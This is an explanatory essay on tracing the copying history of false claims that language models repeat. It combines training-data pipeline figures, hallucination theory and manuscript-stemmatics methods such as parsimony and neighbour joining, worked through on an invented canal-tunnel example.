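# Reconstructing the copying history of false claims that language models repeat

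## What it means to trace a false claim that a model repeats

A language model is a computer program that learns to write by processing a very large amount of existing text. Some of the false claims it writes began as a person's mistake. Other people copied the mistake, and some of the copies ended up in the text the model learned from. Tracing such a claim means working backwards from the model's answer to the documents it came from.

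Editors of ancient and medieval works faced a version of this problem long before computers. Most of the originals are lost, so editors compare the mistakes in the surviving manuscripts to work out which scribe copied from which. Evolutionary biologists later wrote algorithms that infer family trees from shared and differing features, and some textual scholars now run those algorithms on manuscripts. Machine-learning researchers instead search the training text itself or estimate which parts of it changed what the model writes. How much the older methods can add depends a good deal on what happens to a document between its appearance on the web and its use in training.

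### From web page to answer

Most training text starts as web pages. A program called a crawler follows links and saves the pages it finds, and engineers filter these into a corpus, the collection the model learns from. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts at each step for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion, and a last pass to remove repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The team then sampled by topic and estimated quality, and 3.15 billion web documents reached the final mix.

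Deleting near-copies makes a claim's history harder to trace. From each cluster of almost identical pages, the Olmo team kept the one with the latest crawl date, so the page that started a chain of copies may well have been deleted. Deduplication also removes the record of how often the web repeated something, and the team then repeated documents that a classifier rated highly. In one sample setting, they dropped the bottom 40% of documents and included each of the top 5% seven times. A claim's frequency in the training text is therefore a poor guide to its frequency on the web.

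During pretraining, the model then learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus from the ones before it, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The trained model keeps only these weights, which contain no list of sources. When a user asks where it learned something, it generates an answer rather than looking up a record.

Post-training follows, using much smaller sets of sample answers, preferences between answers, or tasks with a reward for success. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for Olmo 3 7B of 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in the intermediate stages and 45 billion in post-training, so post-training accounts for less than one percent of the total. A false claim can enter at any of these stages. It can also pass through another model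 first, because nearly 9% of the tokens in Olmo 3's main intermediate stage were synthetic questions and answers made from Reddit and Wikipedia.

There is little doubt that false text in training data can change a model's answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used Facebook posts claiming that there were more than 180 arson arrests in New South Wales during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, three times each, and gave each resulting model twelve open requests about the fires. After the false posts, 15 of 36 answers asserted arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The three runs on false posts varied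 a lot (5, 2 and 8 answers out of 12), so the exact rate deserves little weight. A bigger problem for tracing is that the models could repeat the arson story without the inflated number, which is the kind of detail that would have identified the source.

A false claim can also enter an answer through retrieval rather than training. Many assistants look up web pages or other documents while answering, and the text they fetch goes into the prompt without changing the weights. Tian and Rizoiu mention that Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading online sources. With retrieval, at least the last step is easier to trace, since the system can log which page it used. Asking the same question with search switched off is a sensible early check. If the model still repeats the false claim, training alone is enough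 to produce it.

A false claim doesn't always come from the page a model fetched, though, because the model can misstate a page that is correct. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) examined 100 unsupported statements from summaries by the better-performing models they tested, and found that 83% came from mishandling the supplied text.

### Origin, route and cause

"Where did this come from?" can mean three different things, which an invented example helps distinguish. Suppose that the canal tunnel at Harnby is 2,194 metres long and that a model gives its length as 2,914. The error began in 1978, when the editor of a parish newsletter swapped two digits. In 2004 a canal enthusiast copied the figure onto a personal website and misspelled the engineer's surname. The website went offline before any crawler saved it, but by then a travel company had copied the paragraph into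 a listing, and a quiz writer had turned it into a question. The listing went into a pretraining corpus and the quiz question into a post-training set.

The origin is the first text to make the claim, here the newsletter. The route is the chain of copies that carried the claim into the training text. Here, every branch of that chain runs through the dead website. The cause is whatever in the training data made the model repeat the claim. If engineers retrain the model without the quiz question and it gives the right length, but deleting the listing instead changes nothing, then the cause is the quiz question, which is a different document from both the newsletter and the website.

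The difference affects both how to correct the claim and how to trace it. Correcting the newsletter would not change what the model says, and deleting the quiz question might not keep the next model from learning the claim, because its training text may include the listing. Searching the training text for "2,914" would find the listing and the quiz question, but not the newsletter or the website. If both surviving copies misspell the surname, the error would point to a common source that nobody can find any more.

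Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. The clean test is to remove a document from the training data and retrain the model, but *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey of tracing methods, calls this infeasible for large models. Researchers instead use estimates such as influence functions, which calculate from gradients how an output would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that the documents containing a fact, which a search would look for, were not always the ones that influenced the model's prediction of it, though the two matched more closely as models improved. Errors in the estimates may explain some of this gap, but some of it seems to be real, since a document can teach a model how to answer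 a type of question without mentioning the fact.

Limited access to training data restricts how far a false claim can be traced. Developers often release a model's weights but not its training data, and *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, notes that access to the weights does not ensure access to the data. For such models, a tracer has to work from public documents and the model's answers.

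### Copied claims and invented ones

Some false claims have no copying history to find, because the model made them up. "Hallucination" is the usual word for any plausible falsehood from a model, whether made up or copied from the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It briefly discusses errors copied from the training text, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", but focuses on showing that pretraining would produce errors even if the training text had none.

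The argument starts with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a rough classifier that accepts a statement if the model assigns it a probability above some threshold and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate. No pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so if the birthday is missing from the corpus, the classifier has no basis for judging a proposed date. A model that has learned the form of sentences about birthdays will still produce one.

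How often this happens depends on how many facts the corpus holds only once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen a single time so far. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, state the bound for arbitrary facts as follows; it holds with at least 99% probability:

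$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the rate of false output, sr the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, |E_c| the number of possible wrong answers to question c, and N the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure is rounded up slightly. With 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, the correction terms subtract about two percentage points, leaving about 18%.

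The theorem has limits that matter for tracing. It describes models after pretraining, and post-training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", although Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving no credit for abstaining when a guess might earn some. It also assumes that the facts follow no pattern. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier, related bound needs a similar condition, that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. The theorem also gives only a lower bound. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times online, so few of them should be one-off facts, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. The *Nature* paper suggests that poor representation inside the model may be the cause.

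Asking a model the same question several times helps a tracer tell an invented claim from a copied one. Different answers suggest that the model is guessing. When researchers asked an open model three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also describes a chatbot that gave three different wrong titles for his dissertation. A claim that stays the same every time is more likely to have been copied, but a model can also make the same bad guess repeatedly.

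Searching the corpus also helps. Ravichander and colleagues did this for several kinds of false claims. They asked models about famous meetings between people whose lifetimes never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. For the three models that described enough such meetings to study, the two names rarely occurred together in any document of the corpora searched, so the models appear to have invented the meetings. In contrast, when models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the correct college was often in the corpus.

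Invented software packages gave the opposite result. Depending on the model, between 38% and 72% of the non-existent package names turned up in a training corpus. Only one of the models, OLMo, had a public training corpus, and its figure was the lowest, at 28 names out of 73. For the other models, the researchers searched corpora that the developers may have used. Several of the matching names are placeholders like "my_class", which a model could produce without copying anyone. Other names correctly referred to files in somebody's own project and became false only when the model presented them as packages that anyone could install, so finding a name in a corpus does not necessarily mean finding the false claim.

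If somebody publishes a model's answer that contains an invented claim, and others repeat the claim, it acquires a copying history that begins with the model.

### Why mistakes are better evidence than facts

If ten websites give the Harnby tunnel's true length, their agreement isn't evidence that they copied one another, because ten people who measured the tunnel would also agree. Agreement on the same wrong length is evidence of copying, because there are thousands of possible wrong lengths and little reason for two people to arrive at the same one independently.

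Courts have long relied on shared errors as evidence of copying. *List Publishing Co. v. Keller*, an 1887 case in New York, concerned two directories of fashionable residents. According to Counsel Stack's *List Pub. Co. v. Keller*, the older book had about 6,000 entries, chosen from the 313,000 names in the general city directory, and its rival had about 3,500. Honest compilers of such books would agree on most names and addresses anyway, but in the opinion, printed in The Federal Reporter, the judge calls the presence of the same errors in both "one of the surest tests of copying". Shared errors created a strong presumption of copying, which clear evidence to the contrary could overcome.

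Two models can make the same mistake without either having learned it from a false document. In Ravichander and colleagues' test, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4 both named "win32com" as an installable package. It is a real Windows module, but programmers install it under another name, pywin32. The training data of any model trained on ordinary code will include the module's name, so both models could have made the mistake from the same true text. Philologists call the independent origin of the same error polygenesis, and it is a constant problem for any inference from shared mistakes.

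Several kinds of evidence bear on whether tracing works. Shared errors can show that texts had a common source, even a lost one, if writers are unlikely to make the same error independently. Researchers can test a method on texts with a recorded copying history to see how often it recovers the true family tree. Case studies can show that a particular error travelled a particular path, but not how common such paths are. Researchers who plant a made-up claim on the web know its origin for certain and can see whether it reaches a model.

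Family trees of models can show when two models agree because one descends from the other. If the training text is searchable, a search can find the documents that contain the claim. Influence estimates can suggest which training examples changed the model's answer, including examples that never mention the claim. Applying these methods to the same claim can show where their results differ, and studying texts or models with many sources can show where a simple tree doesn't fit the history.

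## How shared errors show who copied from whom

Editors spent more than a century developing rules for drawing conclusions from shared mistakes. *On stemmatics and phylogenetic methods* (2017), an introduction on a blog about evolutionary networks, gives the principle as "community of errors implies community of origin". The approach is often called Lachmann's method, after Karl Lachmann, a German classicist who published an edition of the Roman poet Lucretius in 1850. But in Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), Giovanni Palumbo writes that Lachmann contributed little to classifying manuscripts by descent. The French medievalist Gaston Paris was probably the first to apply the idea consistently, in 1872, and the German scholar Paul Maas later turned it into something close to an algorithm.

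### From surviving copies to a lost source

An editor first collects the surviving copies of a work. Philologists call each copy a witness, and the term also suits a web page or a model's answer that contains a version of a false claim. The editor then compares the witnesses and lists the places where they differ. *On stemmatics and phylogenetic methods* cites an estimate by the Italian philologist Paolo Trovato that the full procedure would take 400 person-years for Dante's *Divine Comedy*.

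At each of these places, the editor decides which reading is original and which are errors, a term that includes deliberate changes. Shared original readings, like shared correct facts, are not evidence of copying, and most errors don't help either. As Paolo Chiesa explains in Roelli's handbook, an error is a sign that two copies are related only if two copyists are unlikely to have made it separately and a later copyist is unlikely to have corrected it. Skipping a name in a list of similar names fails the first test because anyone might do it. An obvious slip of grammar fails the second because later copyists may have corrected it in some descendants of the faulty copy.

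Chiesa's example is the *Apocolocyntosis*, Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts, now in St Gallen, London and Valenciennes. Where Seneca wrote "ac talibus" ("and such"), the London and Valenciennes manuscripts have "actibus", which makes no sense there. Two scribes probably didn't make the same error independently, so both manuscripts descend from a lost copy that contained it. Elsewhere all three have "fama" or "famam" (fame) instead of "Fabam", part of a Roman expression for a worthless stage show. That error must go back to a lost ancestor of all three.

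London and Valenciennes also both have "nimium" (a lot) in place of "mimum" (mime). Chiesa gives this shared error little weight as evidence for the pair, because two scribes could easily have made it independently, each replacing a rare word with a common one that resembles it. Much of an editor's skill lies in judging how likely such independent errors, known as polygenesis, are.

According to Maas, if two witnesses share indicative errors, either one descends from the other or both descend from a lost text. A copy should have all the indicative errors of its source and at least one of its own. If each witness has an indicative error that the other lacks, neither can be the source of the other, and the editor has to assume a lost common source.

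Editors then discard any witness that descends entirely from another surviving witness, since anything it adds is a later change. They keep it if the source has lost pages since the copy was made. A copy of a web page made before the owner edited the page would be worth keeping for the same reason.

The editor then counts independent lines of descent. If three manuscripts all descend from one lost copy, their agreement has no more weight than the reading of a single manuscript from another line. Likewise, a thousand websites that repeat one press release count as one witness. When there are three independent lines, the editor can usually accept the reading that two of them share, and so reconstruct the text of their common source almost mechanically. Seneca's satire has only two lines, the St Gallen manuscript and the lost source of the London and Valenciennes manuscripts. When London and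 Valenciennes agree against St Gallen, the editor has to choose on other grounds, such as Seneca's style.

The lost text at the top of the tree, which philologists call the archetype, need not be the author's original. Comparing the three manuscripts leads back only to "fama", and editors restored "Fabam" by conjecture. Someone tracing a false claim faces the same limit. In the Harnby example, the surviving copies would lead back to the dead website but not to the parish newsletter.

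### Bédier's two-branched trees

The best-known attack on the method came from Joseph Bédier, a pupil of Gaston Paris. In 1890 Bédier edited a short medieval French poem, the *Lai de l'ombre*, and drew a tree with two main branches. Paris reviewed the edition and proposed three. Bédier returned to the poem two decades later and began looking at other editors' trees. He found that 105 of 110 had exactly two branches at the top, according to Trovato in Roelli's handbook.

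The number of branches matters because an editor with a two-branched tree has no majority to follow when the branches disagree. The editor then has to rely on personal judgement, which the method was supposed to limit. Bédier suspected that editors unconsciously preferred trees that left them this freedom. He also thought the reasoning was circular, because an editor has to recognise errors before having a family tree to help identify them, and he warned that the upper branches were much less certain than the lower ones. He proposed choosing one good manuscript and printing it with few corrections. He wasn't entirely consistent, as he also accepted a two-branched tree of the *Song of Roland* and used it for his own edition.

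One reply is that two-branched trees can result from the loss of manuscripts rather than from editors' choices. In 1946 Jean Fourquet distinguished the real tree, which contains every copy ever made, from the tree of survivors and their necessary ancestors. An original may have had five direct copies, but if only two of them have surviving descendants, a correct reconstruction will have two branches.

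Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025) tested this with a simulation in *On the Transmission of Texts*. At each step, every manuscript had a fixed chance of being copied and a fixed chance of being lost. Copying stopped after 250 simulated years, and losses continued for another 250. They simulated 10,000 textual histories for each pair of copying and loss rates, and an algorithm drew the correct tree of the surviving manuscripts.

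In the simulations that best matched medieval French tales of chivalry, 60% to 64% of the trees had two branches. Among 117 real trees, 77% did, with an interval of 65% to 86%. The simulations included no biased editor, so editorial bias is not needed to explain most of the pattern that troubled Bédier. Camps and colleagues go a little too far in saying that they have solved his paradox, because their highest simulated figure is just below the interval for real trees and editorial habit could account for some of the difference. They suggest other possible causes, such as manuscripts with unequal chances of being copied or events that destroyed many at once.

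In the simulation's best-matching runs, about 1% of manuscripts survived, and the latest common ancestor of the survivors was typically two generations of copying below the original. Web pages surely have different rates of copying and loss, but the same process should apply to them. A two-branched tree of web pages would not be suspicious in itself, and the page at its root may well be a copy of an earlier one.

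### Counting changes on a tree

Biologists designed their tree-building programs for data such as DNA, which also accumulates errors as cells copy it. To use them on texts, a researcher turns each text into a row of symbols, with one column for each place where the texts differ. Heather Windram and Christopher Howe, in Hoenen's *Evolutionary models in other disciplines*, explain that the programs then need essentially no modification. The format can still limit which variants a researcher includes. *A digital perspective on the role of a stemma* (2025) applied the program PARS to an Old Norse text and used only major variants in the tests, because PARS accepts at most eight different symbols.

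A variation on the Harnby example shows how such programs work. Suppose five web pages survive, all giving the canal tunnel's length as 2,914 metres. The false length connects the pages but doesn't help sort them, since they all have it. They differ in five other details, each marked 0 for the original reading or 1 for a changed one.

| Page | 1. Engineer's surname | 2. Opening year | 3. Number of shafts | 4. Building cost | 5. Canal or railway tunnel |
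|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B share a misspelled surname, which suggests that they belong together, but A and E both call it a railway tunnel, which suggests that A belongs with E. Maximum parsimony resolves such conflicts by looking for the tree that needs the fewest changes in total.

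Counting the changes on a given tree is easy with a rule that the biologist Walter Fitch published in 1971. Each page starts with a set containing its own reading. The calculation then moves inward from the pages. Where branches with sets $S_a$ and $S_b$ meet, the set at the junction is

$$S = \begin{cases} S_a \cap S_b & \text{if the sets have a reading in common} \\ S_a \cup S_b & \text{if they do not, at a cost of one change} \end{cases}$$

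On the tree that joins A with B and D with E, with C attached to the D–E pair, detail 5 needs two changes. A has {1} and B has {0}. These sets share no value, so the junction of A and B gets {0,1} and the count of changes rises to one. D and E also share no value, so their junction gets {0,1} and the count rises to two. C has {0}, which overlaps with the {0,1} of D and E, so the next junction gets {0} and adds no change. That {0} overlaps with the {0,1} of A and B, so the last junction adds no change either.

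Repeating the calculation for every detail, and then for a tree that joins A with E, gives these totals:

| Detail | A with B, D with E | A with E, C with D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 8 |

Five pages can form 15 different trees if every junction splits two ways and no root has been chosen. The best tree needs only six changes, and the other 14 need between seven and nine. The three trees that join A with E need eight each. The best explanation is that the writers of A and E independently mistook a canal tunnel for a railway tunnel, which is an easy mistake to make. Alternatively, E's writer may also have seen A, but a method that allows each page only one source can't represent that.

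A different check also singles out detail 5. Philipp Roelli and Dieter Bachmann proposed it in 2010 as a way to find errors that are good evidence of kinship, and Teemu Roos describes it in Roelli's handbook. If two changes each happened only once, and every copy had one source, then at most three of the four combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 can occur among the witnesses. For details 1 and 5, all four occur: C and D have 00, E has 01, B has 10 and A has 11. So either at least one of the two changes happened more than once, or some page had two sources. Detail 5 conflicts with details 2 and 3 in the same way, and no other pair of details conflicts, so an editor has reason to distrust detail 5 even without an opinion about railway tunnels.

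Counting changes on one tree is quick, but the number of possible trees grows very fast as pages are added. Five pages allow 15 trees, and ten allow 2,027,025. *Can the Language of the Collation be Translated* (2022) gives a figure of 102,515,201,984 trees for ten manuscripts if surviving witnesses can be ancestors of one another and a source can have any number of copies. Roos puts the practical limit for finding a guaranteed best tree at about a dozen witnesses. Beyond that, programs search for a good tree and may miss the best one.

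### Finding the root

The six-change tree shows which pages are close to one another but not who copied from whom. Its pages can form a chain, A–B–C–D–E, with one change between A and B, two between B and C, one between C and D, and two between D and E. The total is six changes whether the copying started at A and ran in order to E or started at E and ran back to A.

In the 1920s Henri Quentin, a Benedictine monk who worked on the Latin Bible, tried to classify manuscripts without deciding in advance which readings were errors. He compared them three at a time and looked for the one in the middle. If manuscript X sometimes agrees with Y against Z, and sometimes with Z against Y, but Y and Z hardly ever agree against X, then X lies between them. By repeating this he could link manuscripts into chains, but he still had to judge which readings were earlier to give a chain a direction.

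In the Harnby table, the labels give that information. If 0 is the original reading everywhere, the source had 00000, which is one change away from B and one away from C. The root is therefore a lost page between B and C. A and B, on one side of the root, inherited the misspelled surname, and C, D and E, on the other, inherited the wrong year. If E had come first, the number of shafts that D and E share would be an original reading and no evidence that they are related. The number in A, B and C would then be the shared error.

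Biologists can choose a root without judging individual readings, but Armin Hoenen writes in Roelli's handbook that their two standard methods hardly apply to texts. One method adds a relative known to lie outside the group, but a newly written claim may have no such relative. The other places the root halfway along the longest path in the tree, which works if all lines change at about the same speed. On the Harnby tree, the longest path runs from A to E and has six changes, so the halfway point is C. The method would make C the original because E's line changed more than A's.

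Someone tracing a false claim has evidence that Quentin lacked. A page that was online in 2009 can't have copied a page first written in 2012. But website owners revise old pages, and a recent page can preserve an old text. The tracer can also look up when the tunnel opened. If one of the years given is correct, it is more likely to be the original, unless a copyist noticed the mistake and fixed it.

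Once the root is in place, Maas's rule applies to D and E. E has both of D's errors, the wrong year and the wrong number of shafts, and adds two of its own, so D could be E's direct source. The evidence doesn't prove it, because a lost page with the same readings as D would have produced the same pattern. By the same rule, B could be the source of A, and C the source of D.

If all of that is right, A, D and E are copies of surviving copies, and an editor would discard them. The remaining two, B and C, agree on details 3, 4 and 5 but disagree about the surname and the year. With one witness on each side there is no majority, which is the situation Bédier described. Only outside knowledge can settle what the lost page had in those two places.

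### Distances and probabilities

Neighbour joining, which Naruya Saitou and Masatoshi Nei published in 1987, reduces each pair of texts to one number, the distance between them. In the example, the distance is the number of details in which two pages differ. Joining the closest pages first can group the wrong pages. D differs from C in one detail and from E in two, so D looks closer to C, even though D and E share an error that C lacks. E is far from every other page because it has changed more.

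Neighbour joining corrects for this by subtracting each page's total distance from all the others. For $n$ pages, it joins the pair with the lowest value of

$$Q(i,j) = (n-2)\,d(i,j) - \sum_k d(i,k) - \sum_k d(j,k)$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between pages $i$ and $j$. The total distances are 12 for A, 11 for B, 9 for C, 10 for D and 14 for E. A and B are one detail apart, so their score is 3 × 1 − 12 − 11 = −20, the lowest of any pair. D and E score 3 × 2 − 10 − 14 = −18, which is lower than the −16 of C and D despite the greater distance between them.

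The program joins A and B and replaces them with a junction $u$, whose distance to any other page $k$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}[d(A,k) + d(B,k) - d(A,B)]$. In the next round, two choices tie, joining D with E or joining C to the A–B junction, and both lead to the tree that parsimony found. An older method, UPGMA, which assumes a constant rate of change, joins C with D instead and produces a tree that needs seven changes.

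Distances are fast to compute, and neighbour joining can handle hundreds of texts, but a single number doesn't show which details two texts share. Measuring distance in letters can also give odd results. Jean-Baptiste Guillaumin points out in Roelli's handbook that the Latin word "experimentum" is six letter changes from both "exemplum" and "periculum", though a scribe might not be equally likely to make the two substitutions.

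A related weakness of parsimony is that its basic form counts every change equally. Likelihood methods give each kind of change its own probability and select the tree that makes the observed texts most probable. Suppose every change in the Harnby table has a 1% chance of occurring each time someone copies the page. Joining A with B means that one change, in detail 5, happened twice, while joining A with E means that three changes, in details 1, 2 and 3, each happened twice. Based on these repetitions alone, the tree that joins A with B is more probable by a factor of about 0.01 / 0.01³, or 10,000.

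Different error probabilities can reverse the result. If writers got the surname, the year and the number of shafts wrong in one copy out of five, but called the canal tunnel a railway tunnel in only one out of 10,000, the repeated errors would have a probability of about 0.008 in the tree joining A with E and 0.0001 in the tree joining A with B. The tree that needs eight changes would be about 80 times as probable as the one that needs six. How likely people are to make each mistake can therefore matter more than the number of mistakes, as editors had long assumed when they weighed errors individually.

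Bayesian methods add an initial probability for each tree $T$ and combine it with the likelihood:

$$P(T \mid \text{texts}) \propto P(\text{texts} \mid T)\,P(T)$$

The popular program MrBayes starts by treating all two-way branching trees as equally probable. It then generates a large sample of trees, a million by default, in which more probable trees appear more often. If A and B were neighbours in 90% of the sampled trees, the program would give that grouping a probability of 90%. This is more informative than a single best tree, but the percentage is reliable only if the assumptions about how texts change are sound. Windram and Howe say that researchers seldom use maximum likelihood on texts, because it is hard to build a plausible model of what scribes do.

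Researchers can sort changes into categories and let the program estimate a rate for each. A spelling change may happen many times across a family of manuscripts, while a sentence was probably rewritten a given way only once. Researchers often drop the kinds of change they consider insignificant, but that can leave little evidence, and it is hard to know beforehand what to drop. Sorting many thousands of changes by hand takes a lot of work, so Robert Turnbull built Rdgai, a tool that uses a large language model to sort them. An editor would still need to check a sample of its decisions, since a systematic mistake could distort the estimated rates and the tree.

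### What paraphrase removes

All these methods assume that each copy has one source and that the same error seldom arises twice. They also need texts with wording similar enough to compare place by place. Scribes who copied word for word produced such texts, but a language model that paraphrases a page may leave hardly any sentence to line up, and it usually removes the misspellings, dropped words and garbled phrases that editors depend on.

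Editors of medieval texts face a milder form of this problem. Chiesa describes a careful scribe who worked from two manuscripts and used each to correct the other. The resulting copy may contain no obvious errors and look like the best witness, but it is the worst for tracing descent because the errors that would show what it was copied from are gone. A language model can do the same with a single source page by correcting it with what it learned in training.

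Suppose a model rewrites page E as a new page, F. The model spells the engineer's surname correctly, as E does, and corrects the opening year. It leaves out the shafts and the cost but keeps the false length and the railway tunnel. F's row in the table is then 0, 0, missing, missing, 1. Adding F next to E on the six-change tree takes one more change, to correct the year. Adding it next to A also takes one, to correct the surname. Attaching it to the lost source takes one too, if F's writer made the railway mistake independently. All three placements are therefore equally parsimonious, although F came directly from E.

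Some methods tolerate moderate rewriting. One that Roos developed with Tuomas Heikkilä and Petri Myllymäki compares passages of about ten words by how well a data-compression program can exploit the strings they share. It still counts two passages as similar if they have the same words in a different order. But a thorough paraphrase shares few strings with its source, and comparing longer passages would not solve this.

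Paraphrase also makes coincidences more common. Two people who ask similar models to rewrite different pages may get the same stock phrase or the same false correction, and a program would treat the match as inherited. *Stemma* (2026), which adapts manuscript genealogy to identify the origin of language models, allows for such coincidences by giving little weight to answers that unrelated models readily reproduce. Heavily altered texts can mislead parsimony even when models don't share habits of wording or correction. Biologists have found that parsimony can group two lines together simply because both have changed a lot, an effect called long-branch attraction, and heavily paraphrased pages would be especially prone to it.

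A model's paraphrase breaks the assumption of a single source only if the model draws on more than one text. It may openly summarise several pages, or it may add something from its training that none of those pages contained.

Comparing facts instead of wording is the most promising way around the problem. Each teller of a folk tale uses different words, but the anthropologist Jamshid Tehrani was still able to apply Bayesian methods to versions of *Little Red Riding Hood* in 2013. Researchers in his field compare features such as story patterns, which they choose by hand. A wrong year or a wrong number of shafts can survive a paraphrase, as a story pattern can survive retelling, and the Harnby table already uses such details.

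However, a claim contains far fewer facts than words. A long manuscript may offer hundreds of places to compare, but a short false claim may have only a number, a name and a date, and a paraphrase can drop any of them. If the railway mistake were the only detail left on the five Harnby pages, it would make A and E look related, and no other detail would show that the match was a coincidence.

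## Tests on texts whose copying history is known

Hardly anyone recorded which manuscript a medieval scribe copied from, so editors can rarely check a finished tree. *Svipdagsmál*, a pair of Old Norse poems, is a partial exception. It survives in 46 manuscripts written between 1650 and 1830, and *Cladistic Analysis of an Old Norse Manuscript Tradition* (Robinson and O'Hara, 1996) describes how Robinson compared 43 of them by computer. According to *Phylomemetics*, a parsimony program's tree agreed very well with one built by traditional means, partly from the scribes' own documentation. But the traditional tree also relied on a scholar's judgement, which makes it an imperfect standard to test against. For a stricter test, researchers asked volunteers to copy texts by hand and recorded every step.

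### Volunteer scribes

Three of these artificial families have become standard tests. *Parzival* is the opening of a medieval German poem in English translation, *Notre besoin* is a French text, and *Heinrichi* is an Old Finnish poem about the death of Bishop Henry. *Parzival* has 21 copies, five of them missing, and each copy has a single source. *Heinrichi* is the largest family, with 67 copies by 17 volunteers, and the hardest, because its makers hid 30 copies, deleted passages from some of the others and had a few volunteers work from more than one source. University of Helsinki researchers ran an open competition on such data in 2006 and 2007, and Teemu Roos and Tuomas Heikkilä compared the methods in a 2009 publication.

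To score a reconstruction, the testers take three surviving copies at a time and check whether copy A is closer to B or to C, counting the links between them. A reconstruction earns one point if it agrees with the true tree and nothing if it reverses the order. It earns half a point if the distances are equal in one tree but not in the other. With $d$ for distances in the true tree and $d'$ for distances in the reconstruction, the points for each trio are

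$$u(A,B,C) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|\operatorname{sign}(d(A,B)-d(A,C)) - \operatorname{sign}(d'(A,B)-d'(A,C))\bigr|$$

The final score is the average over all trios. Guessing scores about 50%, so 75% is only halfway between a guess and a perfect tree. *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology*, by Merivuori and Roos, reports that the best method in Roos and Heikkilä's comparison scored 76% on *Heinrichi*. CompLearn, a program that compares whole texts by how well they compress together, scored 53%.

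Zammit (2024), in *Computational Stemmatology*, ran a range of methods on both *Parzival* and *Heinrichi*. Most were standard tree-building programs, but one came from language processing. It counts words and phrases of up to three words, gives more weight to those found in few copies, and links the copies in the shortest possible network without adding any lost ones.

| Method | *Parzival* | *Heinrichi* |
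|---|---|---|
| Neighbour joining, repeated on 100 random resamples | 84.4% | 59.6% |
| Neighbour joining | 81.5% | 63.3% |
| Maximum parsimony | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| UPGMA | 71.6% | 52.5% |
| Weighted phrase counts, shortest network | 71.6% | 82.3% |

The phrase counts tied with UPGMA for the lowest score in this table on *Parzival* but had the highest score on *Heinrichi*, by 15 points. Zammit suggests that the standard programs did poorly because of the missing copies, the mixed sources and the copies with more than two direct descendants. That may be right, but the phrase-count method can't represent missing copies or mixed sources either, and one good result on one family is weak evidence. How the data is prepared also matters. Neighbour joining scored 67.9% on *Heinrichi* in the Helsinki team's own run, which used the same software but left three outlying copies out of the true tree. The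 University of Helsinki also published the correct answer in 2008, and it acknowledges on its data page the risk that later researchers will fit their methods to it.

None of these scores measures the direction of copying. A tree with the right links and every arrow reversed would get 100%. The Helsinki team therefore added a second score, which takes two copies at a time and checks which is closer to the root. This score is more important for someone looking for the origin of a false claim. Neighbour joining got 58.5% on it, barely better than chance, as expected of a method that doesn't try to find a root.

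Gaps in the texts also cause errors. Merivuori and Roos noticed that CompLearn put copies with a lot of missing text next to one another, whether or not they were related. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this can happen when two copies lack the same passage. If that passage is longer than what either copy lacks alone and makes up no more than a quarter of the text, the less complete copy will look more like the other one than like a complete copy. Filling each gap with words chosen at random from the other copies at the same position raised the score from 53% to 61%. Web pages often quote only part of an article, and two that quote the same paragraph could look related for the same reason.

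The original wording can be reconstructed well even from a poor tree. Hoenen (2015), in *Lachmannian Archetype Reconstruction for Ancient Manuscript Corpora*, used a maximum-likelihood program to build trees for *Parzival* (957 words) and *Notre besoin* (13 copies, 1,029 words). The trees scored only 51% and 55%, but he recovered 96% and 97% of the original words by working up from the bottom of each tree and taking the majority reading at every junction. Choosing the most common reading among all the copies, without using the tree, worked just as well, recovering 96% and 98%.

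These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy, since most words never varied and even random choices scored 80% and 76%. A simple majority also works only if most copies have the correct reading. That was true of the volunteers' copies because their mistakes were scattered, but it won't be true of a widely copied false claim.

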